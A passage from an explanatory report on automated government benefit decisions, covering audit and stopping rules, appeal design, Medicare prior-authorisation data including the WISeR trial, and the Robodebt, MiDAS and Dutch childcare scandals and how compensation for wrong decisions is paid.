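A small rise is much harder to detect, so the office should also combine several months of results. Audits also need to be fast. If the software decides 20,000 claims a month, a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% means 1,000 extra mistakes a month, and if an audit takes three months, 3,000 will accumulate before anyone sees the first result.

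This alarm will usually miss a fault that affects only a small group. Suppose the software starts refusing the 1% of claimants who have records under another name. The overall error rate rises to 11% at most, which sets off the alarm in only about one month in ten. The office therefore needs separate samples for the groups most at risk, and someone to look for a common cause whenever two mistakes are similar.

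### Deciding when to stop

An office should write its stopping rule before the release, when nobody has a success to defend. The rule should specify the error rate that triggers it, the person who must act on it and what happens to the pending cases. It should also forbid drawing a second sample and keeping the better result, which in the example would raise the chance of missing a true error rate of 15% from 13% to 24%.

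Switching the software off also does harm, because it returns everyone to an eight-month wait. With a break-even rate of 23%, software that wrongly refuses 15% of entitled applicants still does less harm than the staff. A sensible response to the first alarm is to send all proposed refusals to examiners, let the software continue approving claims if its false grants are within their limit, and look for the cause. The office should switch the software off completely if its error rate exceeds a ceiling or the break-even rate. For deportations, one alarm is enough reason to stop all automated refusals.

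Once staff find the fault, they should reopen the earlier cases it affected. Repairing the program helps only future applicants.

### Testing again after every change

A test result applies only to the version of the program and the set of rules that were tested. Suppose an old version is wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 past claims and a new one is wrong on 900. The new version may have corrected 500 of the old mistakes and made 400 new ones. The old version would have decided those 400 claims correctly, and the people who made them may have something in common.

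An office can find this out with little staff time by running the new version on a collection of past cases with reference decisions. The collection should include Joan's file and every type of case that has caused trouble before. Reviewers can then concentrate on the decisions that changed. They need to add recent cases regularly, because a developer who sees the same collection too often may produce a program that does well only on those files.

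The software can also become wrong without changing. The 2025 SNAP law stopped households from counting internet fees as a housing cost when a state calculates their benefits, and the Food and Nutrition Service notes that this took effect as soon as the law was enacted. A program that had been calculating a household's benefit correctly could then start to overpay that household. A rule change also makes some of the old reference decisions wrong, so reviewers have to decide those cases again before using them for testing.

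Offices that rent a model from a technology company may not control when it changes. Ho and colleagues cite federal purchasing guidance that encourages agencies to require vendors to restore the previous version if a new one performs badly. A contract should also require notice of any update and let the office keep using the version it tested until it has checked the replacement. A correction to the wording of a letter may need only an afternoon of testing on the stored cases, but a new model should go through the parallel run and the staged release again.

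## Designing appeals that find the mistakes

Audits show an office how often it is wrong, but they correct only the cases in the sample. Most other people who are wrongly refused have to appeal to get the decision corrected. Suppose an office refuses 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 20% of those 1,000 appeal and 70% of them win, appeals correct 140 mistakes and leave 860. Better judges could correct at most 60 more, because the other 800 people never appeal.

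Suppose the office rechecks the 3,000 refusals it is least sure of before anybody appeals, and finds half of the mistakes. The recheck corrects 500 mistakes and appeals correct another 70, leaving 430. Appeals alone would do as well only if 81% of the wrongly refused people appealed.

The table assumes that one in ten of the 9,000 correctly refused people also appeals and loses. In the second row, both groups appeal twice as often. In the last row, the recheck finds 80% of the mistakes.

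| Design | Cases to re-examine | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals only | 1,100 | 140 | 860 |
| Twice as many appeals | 2,200 | 280 | 720 |
| Recheck of the 3,000 least certain, then appeals | 4,000 | 570 | 430 |
| Recheck of every refusal, then appeals | 10,940 | 828 | 172 |

In the first row, 13% of appeals succeed. If only 1% of correctly refused people appealed, 48% of appeals would succeed, even though the office had made the same mistakes.

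### What current reversal rates show

Many American health insurers require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and some disabled people. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, these insurers refused all or part of 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals.

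Appeals changed about 380,000 refusals, and 3.6 million went unchallenged. If one in ten of the unchallenged refusals was wrong, that would be 360,000 mistakes, nearly as many as the refusals changed on appeal. But nobody knows the proportion. A reversal also does not prove that the insurer made a mistake, because the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor sent later. The trade publication Home Health Line reports that in a separate Medicare programme for home health care, 51.6% of first appeals succeeded in 2024, most often because of new documents.

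KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a Medicare Advantage reversal rate of 67% for 2025, which looks lower than earlier figures. The 2025 figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so it isn't evidence that first decisions improved.

Among American workers who applied for disability benefits in 2018, 20.7% won an award at the first stage and another 10.2% after an appeal, according to SSA's *Annual Statistical Report on the Social Security Disability Insurance Program, 2024*. About a third of the awards therefore went to people the agency had first refused. Judges approved 45% of the claims they decided at hearings in 2023 and 51% in 2024, according to NOSSCR's *Daily Dose of Data from SSA* (2025), and 50% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to agency figures reproduced by Nick Ortiz Law, a firm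 that represents claimants. Changes in examiners' accuracy can't explain much of the rise from 2023 to 2024, because many of the refusals under appeal were already more than a year old.

The British government publishes two very different figures for how often tribunals overturn decisions on Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the country's main disability benefit, and neither is an error rate. The Ministry of Justice reports that tribunals reversed 67% of the PIP decisions they heard between April and June 2026, but this covers only people who persisted as far as a hearing. *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, reports that tribunals overturned 3% of initial decisions made after an assessment between 2021 and 2025. This figure counts approvals as well as refusals, leaves out everyone who gave up, and includes recent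 decisions that have not had time to reach a tribunal. It also leaves out the appeals in which DWP changed its decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing, which were about a fifth of all appeals against initial decisions.

### Who does not appeal

Some people don't appeal because they know their claims are weak, which may be why Maestas and colleagues found milder impairments among those who gave up. Others don't know that they can appeal, or how. *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms*, an article by the billing company Sunknowledge, cites a KFF survey in which many insured people were confused about their coverage and the appeals procedure.

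Appeal rates also depend on who stands to gain. KFF's figures for traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, differ widely by service. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Service, 2022 | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Certain hospital outpatient care | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
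| Certain medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

Equipment appeals have by far the highest success rate, but equipment has the smallest share of refusals reversed because so few are appealed. This may be because an ambulance company with a regular patient could lose the income from many journeys, while a supplier may not think one cushion or brace is worth the paperwork. The supplier may also send the request again with better documents. Whatever the reason, an office deciding where to look for mistakes would start with equipment if it used success rates and with ambulances if it counted reversals, so it needs a random sample of refusals from both.

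### Medicare's WISeR trial

In January 2026 the Medicare agency, CMS, began a trial of AI-assisted prior authorisation in six states. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, covers treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests, and a human clinician must review every refusal. The trial is due to run until the end of 2031.

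The companies earn a share of the spending they avert. CMS pays for a refusal only if nobody overturns it on resubmission or appeal. This gives the companies some reason to be accurate, but if wrongly refused patients challenged refusals as rarely as in the first example, a company would still be paid for 86 of every 100 wrong refusals. A poor quality score lowers a company's payments by only 5–10%, according to records that EFF, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the agency.

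The appeal also comes late. A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary, and the company bears the cost of reviewing it again, according to an official Q&A posted by Warren County, NJ. But a formal appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has refused to pay, as National Law Review explains. A patient whose doctor won't take that financial risk gets neither the treatment nor a formal appeal.

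CMS expected answers within 72 hours, but in the first months one request waited 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes the agency's letters to four of the six companies. The company for New Jersey had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, and the company for Arizona had not sent any decision letters. CMS asked Virtix, which covers Washington State, about blank or incomplete letters. EFF's records show that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. The companies that replied blamed the rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems. In April, 16 Washington hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to receive in about two weeks. The letters and the hospital survey are good evidence of delay, but they don't show how many refusals were wrong.

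Use of the targeted treatments fell quickly. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that over six months, patients received 15% fewer steroid injections and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services than trends elsewhere would predict. The gap narrowed after the first three months. The researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Levin-Scherz (2026) points out in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that the data include patients who are not on Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

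Doctors probably never requested some of the missing treatments, because of the paperwork or because they expected a refusal. No appeal system can find these cases. CMS could compare patients' pain, opioid use and later operations in the six states with those elsewhere, which would also help show whether the treatments were wasteful.

### Letters that a person can answer

A refusal letter that says only "insufficient medical evidence" would not help Joan. She could correct the mistake with one phone call if the letter said, "We found no scan of your spine. We searched hospital records under the name on your claim." A useful explanation states which condition she failed, what evidence the office used and what would change the result. Hospitals complained that refusals under WISeR often lacked a clear explanation, which slowed appeals, according to RISE Health's *Another report finds WISeR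 pilot causing longer delays, higher costs*.

Giving specific reasons for a refusal can teach dishonest applicants what to claim next time, and a letter that lists everything may make the one item that matters hard to find. If a language model writes the letter afterwards, it may produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the refusal. The office should therefore take the reason directly from the rule or missing document that caused the refusal.

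Access to the data also lets applicants find mistakes that the office doesn't know about. Joan would see that the file contains nothing under her maiden name. The office may have good grounds to withhold its fraud checks or information about other people, but it has much weaker grounds to withhold an applicant's own records. The reviewer should see everything the software used. Access also has to work in practice. RISE Health reports that in Washington, Virtix showed updates on a request only to the employee who had submitted it, so a colleague could not follow the case.

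Deadlines apply to both claimants and the office. American disability claimants have 60 days to appeal, which lets the agency close old cases but may be too short for somebody in hospital. Accepting late appeals when there is a good reason has little downside. A deadline for the office is weak unless missing it has a consequence. Automatically approving cases that the office hasn't decided in time would push it to act, but would also grant some claims wrongly and might tempt staff to refuse doubtful cases just before the deadline. Automatic approval could be acceptable for a steroid injection but would be reckless for a security check.

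Helping people appeal would reduce the largest loss in the first example, the 80% who never appeal. An adviser can explain the letter and find the missing document. But advisers cost money and may bring in weak appeals along with strong ones, as in the second row of the table. The high success rates that lawyers often cite for their clients exaggerate what help would do for everyone else, because lawyers can choose the strongest cases. An office with a limited budget could phone the people it refused for a missing document, since a short call may settle the matter without an appeal.

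### A fresh decision, and review without an appeal

Having a second person review a case is not enough by itself to find mistakes. In 2025, American disability examiners who reconsidered a colleague's refusal, usually from much the same file, approved 16% of claims, while judges approved 50% at hearings. Part of the gap exists because claimants with weaker cases drop out before the hearing, but judges also meet claimants and receive new evidence, which made a large difference in the 1982 study.

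A human reviewer should be able to ask questions and request documents, and should form a view before seeing the software's answer. A referee who starts from a ruling drafted by AI, as in Nevada, loses some of that independence. The disadvantage is that a fresh decision takes about as long as the first one would have taken by hand.

Automatic review of refusals helps people who would never appeal. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report on early figures from WISeR in Texas, where about 62% of requests were approved at first, rising to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. Physicians approved roughly 22 of every 38 requests that had failed the first check, without anyone having to appeal. The figures cover a short period in one state, and they don't show whether the physicians were right about the other 16.

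In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer upholds its own refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid and the public insurance marketplace have no such automatic check. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in 2025, compared with 47% for Medicaid insurers and 43% for marketplace insurers. According to KFF, the health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers review their refusals more carefully when they know an outsider will see them. The three markets differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

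In the opening table, rechecking all 10,000 refusals corrects 258 more mistakes than rechecking the least certain 3,000, but requires nearly 7,000 more checks. The extra checks may be sensible for deportation or urgent treatment, where each mistake is grave. For a small grant, the office would probably do better to recheck the 3,000 plus a random sample of the rest, because software can be confident and wrong, as it was about Joan.

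### Payment while an appeal is pending

Someone who loses a benefit may be unable to wait for an appeal. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged a system that stopped their welfare payments and offered a full hearing only afterwards. The US Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the hearing had to come first. Recipients had to be told the reasons in advance, be able to speak in person and question hostile witnesses, and have their case decided by someone who had not made the original decision. They could bring a lawyer, but the state did not have to provide one.

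The Court reasoned that stopping welfare might leave an eligible person with nothing to live on while they waited. It added that people who must spend their days finding food are less able to challenge the welfare office, which is another reason some wrong decisions are never appealed. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it declined to extend the same protection to disability benefits.

Joan would get no payment under either ruling, because she has never received the benefit. The Constitution protects people from losing property without fair procedure, and the Court treated an existing welfare payment as something like property. The Court has never settled whether a first-time applicant has a comparable right. Many lower courts have held that applicants are owed a fair procedure, but this does not entitle them to money while they wait for a decision.

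A practical argument for the distinction is that an official has already found a current recipient eligible, whereas nobody has yet found Joan eligible. If every appeal brought immediate payments, people with hopeless claims would have a good reason to appeal. But both groups have rent to pay, so the distinction reflects their legal position better than the harm to them. An office could reduce that harm for refused applicants with no other income by hearing their appeals first.

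Justice Black, dissenting, predicted that if the government could not stop a payment without a full hearing, it would investigate applicants exhaustively before paying them anything, and people in need would wait longer. Protection against wrongly losing a benefit can therefore slow first decisions. An office that automates should measure both how often people wrongly lose benefits and how long first decisions take.

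### Reopening every similar case

If 20% of the people wrongly refused under a faulty rule appeal, and 70% of those appeals succeed, about six people remain wrongly refused for each one who wins. Correcting only the cases of people who appeal would reward persistence and leave most of the harm in place.

To find other decisions affected by the same mistake, an office needs to record why each appeal succeeded. If the reason was new evidence or a different judgement of a borderline case, other decisions may be unaffected. If the cause was a rule, a form or a data source, staff should establish when the fault began and list every decision it could have affected, including those whose appeal deadline has passed. The office can then run the stored cases through a corrected program, approve the clear ones and ask for whatever is missing in the rest, starting with people in urgent need. This works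 only if the office kept the original data and recorded which version of the program made each decision.

Britain has tried this by hand on a large scale. In 2016 a tribunal ruling widened what counted as "social support" in PIP assessments, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2019. The review that followed, described in DWP's *PIP administrative exercise for MM* (2026), ran from September 2021 to November 2025, ending more than nine years after the tribunal's ruling.

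DWP identified about 326,000 claimants who were most likely to gain. It sent letters to another 275,000, who might have gained from a narrower part of the judgment, inviting them to get in touch if they thought they were affected. About 4,800 of them, fewer than 2%, asked for a review. The low response doesn't show how many missed out, because most people in this group may have had nothing to gain. But when claimants have to work out for themselves whether a Supreme Court judgment applies to them, many of those affected won't respond. For people who were terminally ill or had recently died, DWP checked about 31,000 cases itself instead of relying on letters. Claimants could also challenge the outcome of a review, and about 390 got it changed.

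Reopening old cases takes staff away from new ones, and some files will be too old to decide fairly. The office can limit the work by excluding people whose result the corrected rule could not change, as DWP did with those already on the highest rate. It should not exclude people merely because they did not appeal.

### Whether appeals only move the delay

Faster first decisions have already filled Britain's asylum tribunal with appeals, and something similar may be happening with PIP. From October 2025, with more decision-makers, DWP cleared more internal reconsiderations than it received, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*. Between February and April 2026 it cleared 91,000 and received 74,000. About a third of reconsiderations lead to an appeal, so the extra 17,000 would send roughly 6,000 more cases to the tribunal. Between April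 and June the tribunal received 46,000 social security appeals, 55% more than a year earlier. Its queue reached 129,000 cases, and the average case took 37 weeks. Faster reconsiderations are one likely cause, and another is that DWP had begun refusing a larger share of new claims.

The objection that generous appeals only move the delay is partly right when the same staff handle new claims and appeals. Suppose an office has an eight-month queue, and each appeal takes an examiner as long as a new claim. Hearing one appeal then delays everyone in the queue slightly, adding at least eight months of waiting in total. In the first row of the opening table, the office hears about eight appeals for every mistake it corrects, which adds about 63 months of waiting. If 70% of the people in the queue are entitled, they bear 44 of those months. Correcting a wrong refusal saved the equivalent of 40 months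 in the earlier example, so on these figures the appeals do slightly more harm than good.

When the queue is one month long, correcting a mistake adds only about 5.5 months of waiting for entitled people and saves them 47. A faster first stage therefore makes appeals more worthwhile, provided there are staff to hear them. The calculation also leaves out any right to a correct decision. The result is a reason to make appeals cheaper and give them their own staff, but a poor reason to discourage them.

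The office should add those staff before its decisions speed up. If it issues 50% more decisions and the refusal and appeal rates stay the same, it will soon face 50% more appeals, and reviewers take months to train. More accurate software might leave some new reviewers idle, but they could then recheck doubtful refusals, which would reduce appeals further.

### AI on both sides of an appeal

An AI chatbot that explains a refusal letter and drafts a reply could raise the 20% appeal rate at almost no cost. But it would make appealing just as easy for people the office had correctly refused. If 80% of everyone refused appealed, the office in the opening example would receive 8,000 appeals instead of 1,100. Even if wrongly refused people still won 70% of their appeals, this would correct 560 mistakes, slightly fewer than the targeted recheck, which would examine half as many cases.

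An overloaded office would be tempted to let software sort or reject appeals. The software could repeat the original mistake, particularly if the same model made the first decision. Polished writing would also become a poor guide to which appeals deserve attention. If a chatbot invented a medical detail in an appeal, an honest applicant could look like a liar, and software that summarised the appeal could pass the false detail on to the reviewer.

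The office can reduce these risks by asking for facts and documents instead of long arguments. Software can safely check whether a document has arrived, or request it from a hospital, while a person decides any appeal that might fail. Joan's appeal depends on one fact, her maiden name. A form that asked for previous names would collect it without either side using AI.

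## Who bears the cost of the remaining mistakes

In the example where an office wrongly refused 1,000 people, 172 of them still went without what they were due after every refusal was rechecked and appeals were heard. Residual risk is the harm from mistakes that remain after review, monitoring and appeal. The people wrongly refused bear all of it unless a government arranges otherwise. A government could shift part of it to other applicants, the agency and its taxpayers, the software supplier or the official who signed the decision.

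### Five possible payers

Claimants sometimes know things that nobody else does, as Joan knows her maiden name. Someone who lies about their wages should repay the money. But Joan had no way of knowing that her old name mattered, and a mistake would hurt her more than anyone else involved.

Other applicants bear the delay when an office slows down to check more carefully. Suppose 1,000 people each wait three more days, about 100 months in total, and this prevents two permanent refusals that would each do as much harm as 60 months of waiting. The delay is worthwhile, and three days will ruin very few people. Still, these applicants also need money and did nothing to cause the mistakes.

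Taxpayers save money when software replaces staff, and they can share the cost of mistakes so widely that nobody notices it. The agency chose the software and the error rate, so there is a strong case for making it pay, preferably from its own budget.

The supplier can fix a coding fault once for every customer, but it can't prevent mistakes caused by an agency's own unlawful rule. It will also charge more for taking on the risk.

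Making officials pay for mistakes might stop them from signing files they have not opened, as the official in Philadelphia did. But no official could pay for thousands of mistakes, and many would refuse to approve difficult cases.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Suppose an office handles 100,000 claims a year and wrongly refuses 1,000 people because their records are under another name, at a cost of $10,000 each. Adding a question about previous names to the form would cost $50,000, while having every claimant check their own hospital records, at $30 each, would cost $3 million. The office can prevent the mistake most cheaply, but if claimants bear the $10 million loss, adding the question only increases the office's expenses.

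There is also an argument from fairness. In the earlier example, software that wrongly refused 15% of entitled applicants did less total harm than staff who refused 10%. Out of 1,000 entitled people, 850 got their money seven months sooner, saving 5,950 months of waiting. Another 40 permanently lost a benefit that staff would have given them, a loss equivalent to about 2,100 months of waiting. The gain is large enough to compensate these 40 people nearly three times over, so it is hard to justify giving them nothing. But nobody has discovered these 40 mistakes, so a promise of compensation is worth little to them unless the office looks for its own errors.

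### Robodebt

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, claimants bore the risk of mistakes. The government used the scheme from July 2015 to November 2019 to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The Federal Court of Australia explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that the software spread a person's income from tax records evenly over fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported for each fortnight.

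Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and lived on benefits for the second half. Averaging their earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when they earned nothing.

The government then asked the person to disprove the debt. Officials had previously examined the file and sought information from employers. Under the new process, anyone who did not provide details contradicting the figure faced a debt and possibly a 10% penalty, according to a passage from the later Royal Commission reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. People often needed payslips and bank statements from years before. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department could have compelled the production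 of those documents itself.

The government demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis, and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It was slow to correct this even though officials had early warnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) records legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, and public criticism by the end of 2016. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and concluded that the scheme was lawful. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that it was not.

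The commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for cabinet. It did not refer either official for prosecution because their key admissions were inadmissible in criminal proceedings. Personal liability is a weak safeguard if officials can avoid prosecution even after a finding of serious corrupt conduct.

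The government refunded the money and agreed in 2021 to pay another A$112 million. After A$8.4 million in legal costs, this left about A$260 for each of 394,000 people. A second settlement, approved in June 2026, provides A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who choose a fixed sum should get it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

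Claimants carried the risk of Robodebt's mistakes at first, but taxpayers eventually paid much of the bill. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion. This appears to be the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so it includes about A$1 billion that the government never collected. The settlements cost A$660 million, and Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* adds A$971 million in costs across government agencies. Robodebt was part of a package meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years.

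### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with a system called MiDAS. MiDAS compared claims with employers' reports and sometimes spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly across the quarter, including weeks when the person had no job. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire and could treat a missing reply as proof of fraud. Penalties reached four times the alleged overpayment.

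The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) shows how the burden of proof worked. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been eligible and returned the money. When other claimants challenged the accusations against them, lawyers found that the agency could produce no evidence, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). By then some claimants had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

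Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) attributes the often-quoted 93% error rate to an initial state review. A later review covered 62,784 accusations against 49,910 people between October 2013 and August 2015. It reversed 85% of them and led to $20.8 million in refunds, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017).

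Further compensation reached far fewer people. In January 2024, after nearly nine years of litigation, a judge approved $20 million for about 3,200 claimants, Bridge Michigan reports. That averages $6,250 each before legal fees, but the claimants were only about 6% of the people accused. One reason is that people had to begin a claim within six months of first losing money. The settlement therefore excluded anyone whose money the agency had first taken before 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan (2023). Those people could still get refunds, but no share of the $20 million.

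### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands paid parents childcare benefit in advance and checked their entitlement later. A parent who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs could lose the whole year's benefit. For example, a parent who had received €10,000 but lacked proof of a €200 payment might have to repay all of it.

Both software and staff played a part in these decisions. From 2013 the tax authority used a program that gave applications a risk score, and staff checked those with the highest scores. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Officials also stopped payments to groups of parents before finishing their investigations and refused affordable repayment plans to many people they accused of serious fault. A modest suspicion could therefore lead to a demand for tens of thousands of euros, which the parent had to contest with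 old receipts.

The national Ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of parents in 2017, but the highest administrative court continued to support all-or-nothing repayment until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the system in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. By 2025, about 69,000 parents had applied for compensation and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Each is due at least €30,000, so the minimum payments total more than €1.2 billion. Many parents were still waiting for a full assessment of their losses more than ten years after the tax authority had demanded repayment.

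### The fear of defensive offices

An office that must pay for its mistakes may become slow and cautious. Suppose it owes $9,000 for each wrong refusal, and another month of checking would prevent one wrong refusal in every 200 claims. The extra month would save the office an average of $45 per claim in compensation. If 70% of applicants are entitled, and avoiding a month of waiting is worth $550 to each of them, the delay would cost applicants an average of $385 per claim. The office would have a financial reason to delay, even though applicants would lose over eight times as much as it saved.

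The solution is to charge the agency for delay too, just as states should pay for false denials as well as overpayments under SNAP. The agency should pay rather than the individual official, who has the most reason to be defensive when their own savings are at stake. Discipline is better kept for dishonesty or recklessness.

### Pay now, check later

A provisional payment is money that an office pays before it has fully checked a claim. The recipient may later have to repay it. A provisional payment could help Joan more than a faster final decision would. If software found that she probably qualified, the office could start paying her in January while an examiner looked for the scan.

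Suppose the benefit is $1,500 a month and the check takes seven months. For 100 applicants, of whom 70 are eligible, provisional payments prevent 490 months of waiting without money. The 30 who aren't eligible receive $315,000. If the office recovers half of this, it loses $157,500, or about $320 for each month of waiting it prevents. In general, the loss for each month prevented is

$1,500 × (1 − e) × (1 − r) ÷ e

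where e is the share of applicants who are eligible and r is the share of wrong payments that the office recovers.

| Share eligible | Nothing recovered | Half recovered | 80% recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $167 | $83 | $33 |
| 70% | $643 | $321 | $129 |
| 50% | $1,500 | $750 | $300 |
| 30% | $3,500 | $1,750 | $700 |

If preventing a month of waiting is worth $550, provisional payments are worthwhile when applicants have a 70% chance of being eligible, provided the office recovers at least about 15% of the wrong payments. When the chance is 30%, they aren't worthwhile even if the office recovers 80%. The office could therefore pay only people who seem likely to qualify. If it recovers half of its wrong payments, it should pay anyone with at least a 58% chance of being eligible.

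This eases the trade-off between delay and error because a mistaken approval lasts seven months instead of years. The office can use a quick, fairly inaccurate process to decide who gets money now, and a slow, careful one to decide who keeps getting it. Paying half the benefit would halve the possible loss and might still save Joan's flat. Provisional decisions don't work for deportation or surgery, which an office can't later reverse.

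The calculation also assumes that paying first doesn't change who applies. That assumption failed for American unemployment benefits during the pandemic. In 2020 Congress created a benefit for self-employed people and others whom ordinary unemployment insurance did not cover, and at first let applicants certify their own eligibility. Criminals applied with stolen identities. GAO estimated in 2023 that fraud had taken between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. States had recovered slightly more than $1 billion of it.

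Even so, paying quickly may have been the right choice. If 13% of the money went to fraud and almost none of it was recovered, the formula gives a loss of about $220 for each month of waiting prevented, well below $550. For the new benefit alone, the Department of Labor later estimated that about 36% of payments were improper. If all of that money went to ineligible people, the loss would be about $840, and paying first would not have been worthwhile. But some of those payments may have gone to eligible people who lacked the right documents, so the true loss could be much lower.

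Basic checks could have prevented some of the fraud with little delay. The agency that ran MiDAS made more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes, according to a state audit that Bridge Michigan cites. Software can compare a list of claimants with death records in minutes. The agency had earlier accused thousands of honest people of fraud and later paid billions to criminals, so its experience doesn't support either strict or lenient automation in general.

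### Asking for the money back

Provisional payments can cause a second harm when the office reclaims the money. Someone who applied honestly and spent $10,500 on rent can't easily repay it. In 2024 the US Social Security Administration limited its standard deduction for recovering most overpaid retirement and disability benefits to 10% of the monthly payment, then raised the rate to 50% in 2025. On a monthly benefit of $1,500, the lower rate takes $150 a month and clears a $10,500 debt in just under six years. The higher rate clears it in 14 months but takes $750 a month from someone who may have no other income.

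A better rule is not to recover money from people who answered truthfully and could not reasonably have noticed the mistake, because the office was in the best position to prevent it. American law already allows Social Security to waive repayment when a person was not at fault and recovery would cause hardship or be unfair. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) mentions over 62,000 overpayment waivers. But people can't ask for a waiver they don't know about, so an office should check for good faith before it sends a demand.

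This protection costs money. If the office recovered nothing, it should make provisional payments only to people with at least a 73% chance of being eligible, rather than 58%. The higher threshold seems reasonable if it lets people spend the money without fear of having to repay it. Social Security can already pay people with very low incomes who apply for disability benefits for up to six months before it decides whether they are disabled, and it does not normally demand repayment if it decides they are not.

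An office that pursues a debt should have to prove that the debt is owed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials stop recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly requires otherwise, and that Australia restore a six-year limit on recovery. Without a time limit, an honest person may need payslips from an employer that no longer exists. The limit lets some dishonest people keep money, but it also encourages agencies to check sooner.

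### Compensation without a lawsuit

Payments that require an application do not reach many of the people harmed. In Australia, about 125,000 people registered for the second Robodebt settlement, fewer than a third of the 433,000 who had received unlawful demands, although some of them may not have been eligible. By the time of the first settlement, the government had returned 94% of the money it had collected, using its own records to identify refunds. Yet in October 2026 it still asked more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation over unlawful benefit suspensions, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026).

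Compensation should also leave people better off, but a benefits office might take part of it back by counting it as income and reducing the recipient's next benefit. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government proposed a law to prevent this for Robodebt victims. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that Parliament passed it in September 2026.

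Dutch law sets a fixed payment for late decisions. If an authority misses a deadline and still hasn't decided two weeks after the person formally complains, it owes them a daily sum, up to a total of €1,442 at the rates set in 2019. The person doesn't have to prove what they lost because of the delay. But the government suspended these payments for asylum decisions in 2020, when a large backlog made them expensive. An authority has little reason to prevent very long waits if the payments stop whenever those waits occur, so the law should make the payments difficult to suspend.

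An agency could compensate people for wrong decisions from a fund financed by a small charge on each automated case. If software saves $60 of staff time per claim, a $20 charge on 100,000 claims would raise $2 million a year, enough to pay 200 people $10,000 each. The United States funds compensation for vaccine injuries in a similar way, by taxing each dose 75 cents for every disease it prevents. The charge should rise with the error rate, since a flat charge would give the agency no reason to improve.

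An agency can pass some of the cost to its supplier through an indemnity, a contractual promise to reimburse the agency for certain losses. Even an indemnity capped at the $52 million purchase price of MiDAS could have covered the refunds and the main settlement, which came to $40.8 million. The supplier should pay when its program departs from the agreed rules, and the agency should pay when the rules are wrong. Otherwise a supplier could end up paying for a policy it could not change. Whatever the contract says, the agency should compensate the claimant first and resolve any dispute with the supplier afterwards.

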